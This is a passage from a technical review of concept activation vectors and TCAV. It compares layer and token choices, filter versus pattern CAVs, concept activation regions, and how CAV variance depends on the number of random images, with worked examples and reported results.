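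If four of five layers lie above the baseline, the value is $|2(0.8 - 0.5)| = 0.6$. It is 1 if all the layers lie on the same side, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Average layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Share with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

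If the TCAV score in each of eight layers were equally likely to fall above or below the baseline, the layer consistency score would average 0.27, so the layers of ResNet-50 agree far more often than chance would explain. Still, a user who tests only one layer runs a real risk of reporting a result that other layers would not support. The layer consistency score may understate this problem, because chance alone produces higher scores when fewer layers are counted. The chance average is 0.5 with three layers, and the score is always 1 with one layer. The score also does not measure how far each TCAV score lies from the baseline. Neighbouring layers share most of their computation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

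### Rules for choosing a layer

Choosing the layer with the highest held-out accuracy gives the direction that best separates the two sets of images, which suits a user who wants to detect the concept or sort pictures by it. For simple concepts, accuracy is close to its ceiling in every layer, so it is little help in choosing one. With 79 held-out images and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so differences of one or two points between layers may be noise. The penalty may also cause some of the difference, because the same $\alpha$ can have a different effect in each layer. Most importantly, the contradictory layers above were all accurate, so accuracy could not have shown which one to believe. Nicolson and colleagues instead use accuracy as a minimum requirement, which seems better.

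Taking activations from the last convolutional layer puts the vector as close as possible to the output. Nicolson and colleagues argue that earlier activations may contain more information that is irrelevant to the prediction, and that later layers can represent more complex concepts. However, working this close to the output makes the TCAV score of a single CAV either 0 or 1, and fine spatial detail may already be lost. Using the layer just before the last nonlinearity avoids the 0-or-1 score, but not the possible loss of detail.

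Someone who wants to change the network's behaviour can try several layers and keep the one where the intervention works best. Delzer and Bender did this when they used CAVs to remove spurious features from ResNet-18 classifiers. They searched over layers and other settings together, including the kind of CAV and whether to pool the activations, and kept the combination with the best validation accuracy averaged over four groups. Each group combined one of two classes with the presence or absence of the spurious feature. The best layer by this rule may be one where the CAV overlaps little with features the network legitimately needs, even if the concept is easier to detect at another layer.

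The rule is unreliable when there are few validation pictures. In most of the datasets, the rare groups had just two validation pictures each, so one picture could shift the average by 12.5 percentage points. Suppose a correction at one layer gets 60% of a rare group right and a correction at another layer gets 40%. If we judge them by two pictures and their errors are independent, the better layer scores higher only 48% of the time. They tie 35% of the time, and the worse layer scores higher 18% of the time.

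Delzer and Bender saw signs of this problem. On synthetic pictures of squares, one CAV-based correction reached an average group accuracy of 79.6% with the true group labels, but 86.8% with labels from an automatic clustering method, whose errors should have lowered the accuracy. They think the two-picture groups are the most likely reason for such reversals. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also saw a small reversal on photographs of ovarian follicles, where the smallest group had about twelve validation pictures. Picking the most effective layer also doesn't test whether the vector represents only the intended concept. A vector that mixes stripes with grass may change the output more than one that represents only stripes.

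Computing CAVs in every layer reveals disagreement between layers, although it doesn't optimise anything. Nicolson and colleagues recommend using several layers for this reason, but they consider using all layers of a network like ResNet-50 computationally infeasible. With 120 concept images and 30 random sets of 120 images, the flattened activations of layer2 alone take up about 6 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format. Testing more layers also increases the chance of a false positive. With eight independent tests at a threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one is 8%. Looking at all the layers and reporting the most striking one is therefore worse than picking one in advance.

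To test sensitivity, a reasonable compromise is to choose three or four layers in advance, spread over the later half of the network but before its last nonlinearity. The user then discards any layer where the concept classifier's accuracy falls below a set minimum and reports the results for all the others. If those results disagree, she can make claims about individual layers but not about the whole network. To remove a feature or steer the network, she should choose the layer by the intervention's effect on a validation set, provided the set contains enough images of every relevant group.

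### Which tokens to use in a transformer

In a transformer, the user also has to choose which tokens to use within a layer. The standard model ViT-B/16 divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Every layer outputs 768 numbers for each patch and another 768 for the class token, an extra vector from which the network computes its prediction. These sizes stay the same at every depth, unlike in ResNet-50. The user can train the classifier on the class token, on the average of the patch tokens, on individual patch tokens, or on all 197 tokens flattened into one vector of 151,296 numbers.

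The design of the network rules out some combinations of layer and token. Before the first layer, the class token is the same learned vector for every picture, so no classifier can find a concept in it. Information about the picture is added to it only in later layers. After the last layer, the class scores depend only on the class token, so the gradient for every patch token is zero. The conceptual sensitivity to a CAV trained on patches is therefore also zero, even if its classifier is perfectly accurate. This makes the class token an option for late layers and patch tokens an option for earlier ones. Some transformers average the patch tokens to make their prediction, so their patch tokens can be used even after the last layer.

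Training on individual patches requires knowing which patches show the concept, for example from a segmentation like the one in *ConEx*. Otherwise, every patch of grass in a picture labeled "striped" counts as a positive example.

Goldberg and colleagues compared ways of combining the tokens' scores to decide whether a picture contains a concept. They used linear classifiers on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that takes text and images, and chose the best layer for each concept using validation data. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, on three collections of labelled photographs.

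| | Class token | Average over tokens | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The highest-scoring token also did best on three text datasets, but there the class token did better than the average. Detection was usually most accurate when the threshold was so high that only 5–10% of the tokens showing the concept exceeded it.

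An average can miss a concept that covers only a small part of a picture. Suppose that stripes cover 10 of 196 patches, each with a score of 5, and that the other patches score 0. The average is 0.26. A picture without stripes whose patches all score a meaningless 0.3 has a higher average, but its highest score is far below 5. However, a single stray patch with a high score can make the maximum misleading. Goldberg and colleagues report that most pictures with a concept contain at least one token above the 2% cut-off, but with 196 patches, a picture *without* the concept would have about four such tokens on average. Their detection scores are better evidence because they account for false alarms.

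They also offer an explanation for why the strong signals end up in few tokens. Transformers exchange information between tokens through attention heads, and some heads both read and write along a concept's direction. In a simplified model of one such head, the gap $\Delta$ between two tokens' scores grows from one layer to the next as

$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = (1 + \lambda \gamma V)\, \Delta ,$$

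where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ measure how strongly the head reads and writes along the direction, and $V$ is the variance of the scores, weighted by attention. When the weighted scores are skewed towards high values, gaps between the highest scores grow fastest. With enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among the high scores disappear again. When the researchers switched off heads of this kind, the gap between the highest scores and the rest shrank more than when they switched off random heads. The model would give a reason to avoid both the earliest and the very last layers, although it doesn't predict at which layer the turning point comes.

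These experiments address how to interpret a concept vector's scores, not which tokens to train it on. The choice of tokens also changes the intervention that the CAV represents. Training on the class token corresponds to shifting that token alone, while training on the average of the patches corresponds to shifting every patch. An undecided user can train both CAVs at a layer before the last and compare the signs of their sensitivities on the same images.

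## Which classifier gives the best direction?

The best choice depends on what the vector is for. A linear classifier estimates the direction that best detects stripes in a picture, while the difference of means estimates the direction in which stripes change the activations. These directions can be 45 degrees or more apart. Conceptual sensitivity should describe how a class score responds when the concept changes, so the difference of means is the better choice for measuring it.

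### What each method optimises

Let $\delta$ be the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the random images. Let $W$ be the within-set covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies inside the two sets and which activations vary together.

| Method | What it optimises | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | a wide gap between the sets, with few images inside it | weighted sum of the activations in or near the gap |
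| Logistic regression | the probability of the correct labels | weighted sum of all activations, with most weight on the hardest images |
| Ridge regression | squared error in predicting the label from the activations, plus an L2 penalty $\lambda$ | $(W + \lambda I)^{-1} \delta$ |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | distance between the means relative to the spread within the sets | $W^{-1} \delta$ |
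| Difference of means | squared error in predicting the activations from the label | $\delta$ |

Textbooks usually write ridge regression with the pooled covariance of all the images, which gives the same direction because pooling only adds a multiple of $\delta\delta^\top$ to $W$. With $\lambda = 0$, ridge regression gives the LDA direction. As $\lambda$ grows, the identity matrix $I$ outweighs $W$ and the direction approaches $\delta$, a limit that *Concept Activation Vectors* also derives. The SVM and logistic regression have no such formula, but when the concept and random sets are the same size, a strong penalty also gives them the difference-of-means direction, as the hand example showed for the SVM.

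Two recent methods give the difference of means under other names. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, introduced the pattern CAV, which turns the classifier's regression around. It predicts each activation from the concept label $t$, and the slopes form the vector:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} .$$

If $t$ is 1 for concept images and 0 for random images, each slope is the difference between the two means, so $h = \delta$. The regression form matters only if the user has graded labels, such as the share of a picture that stripes cover, or adds a constraint that keeps most entries of $h$ at zero. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name, whose vector differs from the difference of means only in length, so evidence about one method is also evidence about the other.

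### Why the best separator need not point along the concept

Suppose that a layer has two activations. One responds to stripes and to brightness, and the other responds only to brightness:

$$a_1 = c + d, \qquad a_2 = d .$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a striped picture and 0 for any other. The brightness $d$ is unrelated to stripes and varies in the same way in both sets. Subtracting the activations gives $a_1 - a_2 = c$, so a classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ detects stripes perfectly. But adding stripes to a picture moves its activations from $(d, d)$ to $(1 + d, d)$, a change of $(1, 0)$. The cosine similarity between the classifier's weights and this change is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, an angle of 45 degrees.

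The second activation is unrelated to stripes, but it gets a negative weight because subtracting it cancels the brightness in the first. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, since the average brightness is the same in both sets.

This can make the conceptual sensitivity nonzero when the concept has no effect, or zero when it has one. If a class score depends only on $a_2$, its gradient is $(0, 1)$ and stripes have no effect on it. But the classifier's CAV, $(0.71, -0.71)$, gives every picture a sensitivity of $-0.71$ and the class a TCAV score of 0, as if stripes strongly lowered the class score. If the gradient is $(1, 1)$, adding stripes raises the score, but the sensitivity is zero. The difference of means gives the correct sensitivities, 0 for the first gradient and 1 for the second. More images wouldn't correct the classifier's CAV, because $(1, -1)$ is the best separator.

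In a real layer, the disturbance doesn't cancel perfectly. Let $d$ have variance $s^2$, and add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each activation. Ridge regression then gives the direction

$$(s^2 + \sigma^2 + \lambda,\ -s^2) .$$

The table uses $s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, with normally distributed disturbances and sets of equal size.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Angle to the concept's effect | Accuracy |
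|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 42 degrees | 87% |
| 1 | 25 degrees | 79% |
| 10 | 5 degrees | 70% |
| very large (difference of means) | 0 degrees | 68% |

In the table, the direction improves as held-out accuracy falls, so a user who tunes the penalty for accuracy would choose $\lambda = 0$ and get the worst direction.

The argument comes from a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues on interpreting the weights of linear models in brain imaging. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, the way the signal shows up in the measurements. In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues applied the distinction to explanations of a neural network's individual predictions. Pahde and colleagues then applied it to CAVs, and they call the usual vector a filter CAV.

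They also show that the problem isn't specific to ridge regression. When two weight vectors put the same distance between the average scores of the two sets, logistic regression has a better expected fit with the vector that makes scores vary less within each set. The SVM has a wider expected gap with that vector, given enough images and a condition on the vectors' lengths. Both methods therefore tend to tilt away from the concept's direction when doing so cancels a disturbance.

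The scale of the activations can cause a similar error without any disturbance. If the first activation becomes ten times larger, so does the concept's effect on it, but unpenalised logistic regression gives that activation a tenth of its previous weight. If the effect and the weights both pointed along $(1, 1)$ before, they now point along $(10, 1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$ respectively, which are 79 degrees apart.

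### When the methods agree

Ridge regression, LDA and the difference of means all give the same direction if the spread within the sets is isotropic (equal in every direction), which makes $W$ a multiple of the identity matrix. More generally, they agree if $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $W$, meaning that $W$ stretches $\delta$ without turning it. In the brightness example, $W$ turns $(1, 0)$ towards $(1, 1)$, so the methods disagree.

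Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on Shashua's 1999 result that the SVM's direction equals the LDA direction computed only on the support vectors, the images that lie on the edge of the gap or inside it. The SVM also gives the difference of means if every image is a support vector, the sets are the same size, and the spread is isotropic.

The condition on support vectors is fairly realistic, because most images become support vectors when there are far more dimensions than images. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs on activations from a late layer of seven networks, using 50 concept images and 50 random images. Depending on the network, 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to nearly 100% of the random images were support vectors. They acknowledge that the other assumptions are strong and unlikely to hold in practice. Real activations vary together, for example when many channels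 respond to brightness.

### Tests against a known direction

To find out which vector is closer to the concept's effect, Pahde and colleagues built datasets in which they could add or remove the concept themselves:

- They wrote a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin lesions.
- They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups.
- They rendered ten classes of cartoon birds, each defined by one body part, such as the wings or the beak, with all the other parts random.

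For each picture, they subtracted the activations without the concept from the activations with it, then averaged the cosine similarity between the CAV and these differences. The pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older image classifier, and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it, as expected from the brightness example. Rescaling the activations before fitting improved the classifiers' directions, but the pattern CAV was still closer in the layer they tested.

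The measure suits the pattern CAV, because a difference of means estimates the average of these changes. The test still isn't circular, because a user who asks how the class score responds to a timestamp wants to know what adding the timestamp does to the activations. But the result shows only that the pattern CAV is better for that question.

The researchers also computed TCAV scores for the cartoon birds. Each class depends on one part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. They measured this distance, which can be at most 0.5. The pattern CAV reached the maximum on VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the CAVs from four kinds of classifier did not. On ResNet-18, all the methods reached it. This may be an artefact of the layer, because a single CAV's score at the output of the last block can only be 0 or 1, as the previous section explained. The measure also ignores the sign, so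 a CAV that pointed away from "wing" for every picture would also reach the maximum. The maps of where each CAV affected the score are better evidence about the sign. With the pattern CAV, the positive sensitivity was concentrated on the relevant body part, while the SVM's CAV gave noisy maps that could add up to the wrong sign.

### Correcting a network with each vector

If a CAV for "timestamp" is accurate, it should also help stop a network from using timestamps. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with an extra loss term, $(\nabla h \cdot v)^2$, which penalises sensitivity to the CAV $v$. They then measured accuracy on clean pictures and on a biased test set in which every picture contained the artifact.

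| Network and artifact | Biased set, no correction | Biased set, SVM | Biased set, pattern | Clean set, no correction | Clean set, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

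The pattern CAV gave the best accuracy on the biased set in three of the four cases. However, it lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points in one of these cases and five in another, so some of the improvement may come from a correction that also suppresses useful features. The advantage was clearer on VGG-16. According to a saliency method, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the network's evidence before correction, 26% after correction with the pattern CAV, and 55% after correction with the SVM. The pattern CAV reduced clean accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.80.

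For real adhesive bandages in the skin photographs, the choice of classifier made little difference to ResNet-18's accuracy. It was 0.79 on the biased set with or without any of the corrections, because the network hardly relied on the bandages before correction.

Delzer and Bender later tested this kind of retraining independently, along with the correction that inserts a step at the cut. In their study, methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds altered pictures to the training data and uses no CAV. They tuned the kind of CAV together with the layer and other settings, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice of estimator contributed.

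### Speed and similarity to the SVM

Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend the difference of means, which they call FastCAV, mainly because it is fast. They compared it with a linear SVM on eight image classifiers, using texture concepts from Broden. Each CAV came from 60 concept images and 60 random images, and they repeated each comparison with 30 random sets. FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average. In the layer before the output of ResNet-50, FastCAV took about 0.3 seconds to compute a CAV, and the SVM took 13.8 seconds. This hardly matters for one concept, but 48 concepts with 30 random sets each would take about seven minutes with FastCAV and five and a half hours with the SVM.

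The two methods gave similar vectors. Averaged over layers and concepts, the cosine similarity was between 0.81 and 0.90 in the seven networks for which the SVM finished within four days. SVM vectors from different random sets resembled each other much less. The TCAV scores also led to similar conclusions. In GoogLeNet, for example, "red" was the most important of four colours for "fire engine" with both methods.

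These results can be reconciled with those of Pahde and colleagues, who found that the two vectors diverge, because a cosine similarity of 0.81 is still an angle of 36 degrees. The two sensitivities will agree if the gradient of the class score lies mostly along the difference of means, but they can have opposite signs if it lies mostly along a disturbance. The concepts also differ. Textures such as "striped" probably shift the average activation far from that of ordinary photographs, while a timestamp in the corner of a skin picture shifts it only a little, so disturbances can affect the classifier more.

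In a smaller run, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared held-out accuracy for more methods. The table shows three of the eight networks.

| | FastCAV | SVM | LDA | Logistic regression | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| RegNetY | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

LDA is the best separator in theory if the activations are normally distributed with the same covariance in both sets, but it did badly on most of the networks. It requires estimating $W$, which has about 10 billion entries in a layer with 100,352 dimensions, and 120 images are too few for that. A penalty solves this problem by replacing $W$ with $W + \lambda I$. Ridge regression was also about nine times faster than the SVM on ResNet-50, so a user who wants a classifier can avoid the SVM's running time.

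Robustness is another reason, besides speed, to use the difference of means. *ConEx* chose it for this reason, citing a 2019 finding by Martin and Weller that it is less sensitive to perturbations than an SVM.

### What the classifier's normal does better

A classifier is the better choice for detecting whether a picture shows stripes. In the brightness example, projecting a picture onto $(1, 0)$ gives $c + d$, so a bright picture without stripes can score higher than a dark one with them. Projecting onto $(1, -1)$ gives $c$, whatever the brightness. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifiers for detection. One application that relies on detection is the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which replaces a layer's activations with their projections onto a set of CAVs and trains a new classifier on those projections. The new classifier can compensate for a tilted direction, but the projections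 must still separate the concepts well.

The difference of means can fail badly as a detector. In one late layer of ViT-B/16, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a concept that the SVM detected with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with 55%. The accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was better in most of these cases. They attribute the cases where the SVM did better to the concept's two means being close together relative to the spread of the images.

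The brightness example can reproduce the gap. If $d$ has a standard deviation of 4 and the noise in each activation has a standard deviation of 0.215, the best separator is 95% accurate and the difference of means is 55% accurate. With unlimited images, the difference of means would still point exactly along $(1, 0)$. But with 60 images in each set, the average brightness of the two sets typically differs by about 0.7 by chance. The estimated direction is then something like $(1.7, 0.7)$ or $(0.3, -0.7)$, and the second is 67 degrees off. Low accuracy is a reason to check how much the vector changes with new images, though it doesn't prove that a difference of means points the wrong way.

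The difference of means also doesn't remove features that are more common in the concept set. In the earlier example with stripes, grass and animals, it was 25 degrees from the stripes direction. LDA divides each feature's difference in frequency by its variance within the sets. Stripes vary much less within each set than grass and animals do, so LDA gives stripes far more weight. If the features occur independently within each set and nothing else varies, the angle between LDA's direction and the stripes direction is 4 degrees.

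Most of this advantage disappears when other things vary too. If every direction has an additional variance of 1, in units of the squared length of a feature's vector, the LDA direction is 22 degrees off. Still, the example shows that pattern CAVs ignore only distractors that are equally common in both sets. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

Removing a concept from a layer takes both vectors. Let $w = (1, -1)$ be the classifier's weights and $p = (1, 0)$ the concept's effect. The weights measure how much of the concept is present, and subtracting that amount along $p$ removes it:

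$$a - (w \cdot a)\, p = (c + d,\ d) - c\,(1, 0) = (d,\ d) .$$

The result is what the activations would have been without stripes. If the user instead removes the component along $w$, she gets $(d + c/2,\ d + c/2)$, which still depends on the stripes. Removing the component along $p$ gives $(0, d)$, which no longer depends on the stripes but also loses the brightness in the first activation. The introduction's correction step uses one CAV for both tasks, so it has one of these faults whenever $w$ and $p$ differ.

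### Vectors built from the boundary

Walker builds concept boundary vectors from pairs of activations on either side of the border between two concepts. He scales the difference within each pair to length one, then optimises a single vector to maximise its average cosine similarity to these differences.

One experiment compared boundary vectors with ordinary CAVs in a 64-dimensional layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Moving along the boundary vector almost always raised the target digit's score more than moving along the CAV did. But the direction that raises the score the most is the gradient, whether or not it represents anything a person would recognise, so a larger increase isn't strong evidence of a better concept vector.

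Walker also tested whether the vector from digit 1 to digit 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 resembles the vector from 1 to 3. Boundary vectors passed more often than CAVs. But unscaled differences of means pass by construction, since $(\mu_2 - \mu_1) + (\mu_3 - \mu_2) = \mu_3 - \mu_1$, so the test gives no reason to choose the slower boundary method over subtracting means. Walker also mentions adversarial CAVs, which Soni and colleagues proposed in 2020 to make the vectors more effective and robust. The comparisons by Pahde and Schmalwasser described above don't include boundary vectors or adversarial CAVs.

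### Concepts that no hyperplane separates

All of these methods assume that one direction can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that nothing in training requires a network to arrange its activations this way, because the training labels name classes and not concepts. Their example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the average activations are $(1, 1)$ for tigers, $(-1, -1)$ for zebras, $(1, -1)$ for lions and $(-1, 1)$ for cows. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

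The best line classifies three of the four animals correctly. The difference of means is zero, because both the striped and plain animals average $(0, 0)$. No other estimator could do better, because the concept has no single direction here. Turning a lion into a tiger adds $(0, 2)$, while turning a cow into a zebra adds $(0, -2)$.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region that can consist of several clusters. They start from a kernel $\kappa(a, a')$, a function that is large when two activation vectors are close together and small when they are far apart. With $N$ images in each set, the concept density at a point $a$ is

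$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^{-}) ,$$

where $a_i^{+}$ are the activations of the concept images and $a_i^{-}$ those of the negative images. The density is positive where concept images are more concentrated. To avoid comparing each new picture with every example, they train an SVM with the same kernel, which keeps only the support vectors, and define the concept activation region as the points it labels positive.

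On networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, the regions were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers, especially in the deeper layers. The tests used 200 examples in each set and 100 held-out examples. The deeper layers have fewer dimensions, and according to the paper, linear separation gets harder when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples.

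However, a region has no single normal vector. The gradient of $\rho$ gives a direction at every point, but the direction changes from picture to picture, so it can't serve as one CAV for steering or comparing concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's pictures that lie inside the region. The correlation between this share and the true proportion of pictures showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores.

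This comparison favours the regions, because the TCAV score isn't an estimate of how often a concept occurs. A good detector would match the true proportions even if the network didn't use the concept. The system for grading spoken English, for example, encoded the speaker's gender but was almost insensitive to it. The region score can show that a layer distinguishes a concept, but not that the class score depends on it.

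It is also unclear how often users need regions. In their case study, on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel, and the classifiers for the five cancer grades were 90–100% accurate. A user can check whether her concept needs a region by training a linear SVM and a kernel SVM on the same activations. If the kernel SVM is much more accurate on held-out images, she can look for clusters in the concept set, such as striped cats and striped horses, and train a separate CAV for each. Each cluster needs negatives of the same kind, such as plain cats for the striped cats, or its vector will represent the animal as well as the stripes.

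## How many random images and repeated runs are enough?

The number of images and runs depends on whether the user needs a stable vector or a stable TCAV score. For the vector, one large random set is best, but adding images barely helps once the set is several times the size of the concept set. For the score, averaging ten or twenty runs with about 100 random images each works well on ResNet-50, although small random sets pull the score towards 0.5.

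### Three sources of variation

Two people who build a CAV for "striped" in the same layer may get different vectors if they use different random images or different concept images. Randomness in the solver, such as the order in which it processes the images, can also change the vector.

The variation between runs that comes from the solver is avoidable. With an L2 penalty, exactly one weight vector minimises the objective, so a solver that runs to convergence returns the same vector from any seed. If fits to the same images differ noticeably, the solver is stopping too early. Computing the vector as a difference of means requires no solver.

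Wenkmann and Garreau tested how the solver affects CAVs from a small network that predicts income from census data. Changing the seed for the initial weights had almost no effect on how much the CAVs varied, so they conclude that the draw of random examples matters most. The amount of variation differed between Adam, AdamW and SGD, but it fell with all three as the number of random examples grew. A stronger penalty also made the CAVs more stable. The tests used only tabular data, and changing the initial weights isn't the same as changing the order of the images, so the solver could still matter in an image network.

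A user can measure all three sources of variation in the layer she is studying. She refits the vector with new seeds on the same images, then redraws the random images, then redraws the concept images from a larger pool, and records how much the vectors vary each time.

### The variance theorem

Wenkmann and Garreau prove how fast the variation from the random images shrinks. They hold the $M$ concept images fixed, draw $N$ random images independently from the training set, and fit a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. As $N$ grows, the distribution of the weights $w_N$ around a limit $w_\infty$ approaches a normal distribution:

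$$\sqrt{N}\,(w_N - w_\infty) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma) .$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on $N$, so the total variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) is about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. Using ten times as many random images cuts the variance to a tenth and the CAV's typical distance from its limit to about a third. The conceptual sensitivity of a picture with gradient $g$ has a variance of about $g^\top \Sigma\, g / N$, which also falls in proportion to $1/N$.

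In plain words, the theorem assumes the following:

- The random images surround the average concept image. In whatever direction one looks from it, a non-negligible share of the random images lies that way.
- The weights converge to some fixed vector, and $N$ times the exponential of the intercept converges to a constant, so the intercept falls roughly like $-\log N$.
- Extreme activations are rare among the random images.
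- Very large deviations of $w_N$ from its limit are also rare. Only the statement about the variance requires this.

The second assumption already includes the vector's convergence, so the theorem proves only how fast it converges. The theorem also does not account for the solver, and it describes a limit in which $N$ grows while the number of dimensions stays the same. A layer with 100,352 dimensions and 300 random images is far from that limit, so experiments are needed to determine whether the variance falls as $1/N$ there.

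The proof also shows what the limit is. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty (scikit-learn's $1/C$) and $\bar{a}_C$ is the average activation of the concept images, its equations give

$$w_\infty = \frac{M}{\lambda}\left(\bar{a}_C - \tilde{a}_R\right),$$

where $\tilde{a}_R$ is a weighted average over all possible random images. An image with activations $a$ has a weight proportional to $e^{w_\infty \cdot a}$, so the random images that look most like the concept count most. With unlimited random images, logistic regression thus becomes a difference of means with uneven weights, and a strong penalty evens them out. The concept images enter only through their average.

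Wenkmann and Garreau extend the theorem to the hinge loss, but there it gives little information about the direction. The objective averages the loss over all images, so the concept images' share of it vanishes as $N$ grows. A classifier that labels every image "random" is then nearly optimal, and the best weights shrink towards zero. Their squared length falls at least as fast as $1/N$, so the variance does too, even if the direction keeps changing. For the difference of means with the concept images fixed, the total variance is exactly the variance of a single random image's activations divided by $N$, for every $N$.

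### Measurements on ResNet-50

To test the prediction, Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value, they computed 50 CAVs, each with a new random set drawn with replacement from a pool of 1,000 images, and measured the total variance of the 50 vectors. They repeated this ten times, though the caption for the difference of means gives five. They then fitted $a/N + b$ to the averages for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". The table shows the fits for layer2 and the values I computed from them.

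| | Fitted curve | $N = 10$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.0999$ | 0.871 | 0.177 | 0.126 |
| Hinge loss | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.789 | 0.518 | 0.498 |
| Difference of means | $7.24/N + 0.0106$ | 0.735 | 0.083 | 0.035 |

The rows are comparable only if all the vectors have the same length, because doubling a vector's length quadruples its variance. The definition of variability uses the weights as they are, and the protocol doesn't mention rescaling them. However, the weights may have been rescaled to unit length, because all three estimators start with a total variance just below 1, the maximum for unit vectors. Raw weights from different estimators can differ greatly in length, but they could also happen to produce variances in this range.

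Comparing values within a row is safer, because a constant scale factor cancels out. From $N = 10$ to $N = 300$, the variance falls by 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and 37% for the hinge loss. If variance were proportional to $1/N$, it would fall by 97%. The fits for layer3 follow the same order.

The difference comes from the constant $b$, the floor that remains however large $N$ gets. At $N = 300$ it accounts for 98% of the variance with the hinge loss, 80% with logistic regression and 31% with the difference of means. The theorem has no such floor, so something else must produce it. One possible cause is a solver that stops early, which would explain why the share is smallest for the difference of means. Another is that the variance may fall more slowly than $1/N$ while $N$ is small, and the fit compensates with a constant. Rescaling the vectors to length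 one would flatten the start of the curve in this way, because it caps the variance at 1. The fit only uses values of $N$ up to 300, so it can't show whether the floor would remain at 3,000.

Users can avoid the problem of scale by dividing each vector by its length and computing the average cosine similarity between runs. For unit vectors with total variance $V$, this average is $1 - V$. If the vectors in the table have length one, two runs with 300 random images have an average similarity of 0.97 with the difference of means, 0.87 with logistic regression and 0.50 with the hinge loss. The hinge-loss figure would fit Schmalwasser and colleagues' finding that SVM vectors from different random sets differ a lot.

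The same calculation gives a rough way to choose $N$. The user builds about ten vectors at each of two sizes, say 50 and 200, computes $V$ for both, and solves for $a$ and $b$. She then needs about $a/(V - b)$ random images to reach a target $V$. With the difference-of-means fit above, an average similarity of 0.95 takes about 184 random images. With the hinge loss, no number of random images would be enough according to the fit, so she would need to check the solver or change the estimator.

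### Why the TCAV score can stay unstable

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and a sign can keep changing after the vector has almost settled. Suppose that a picture's sensitivity varies between runs like a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, as the theorem suggests. It is then positive with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

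where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$, the sensitivity is positive in 62% of runs with 10 random images, 84% with 100 and 96% with 300. If $\mu = 0$, it is positive in half the runs, whatever the value of $N$.

Wenkmann and Garreau use the term "borderline points" for pictures whose sensitivity is at or near zero. Because every picture's sensitivity depends on the same CAV, the sensitivities of borderline pictures can change sign together instead of cancelling out. If this happens to 20 of 50 zebra pictures, the TCAV score changes by 0.4. In many of their experiments, the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off, and they attribute this largely to borderline points.

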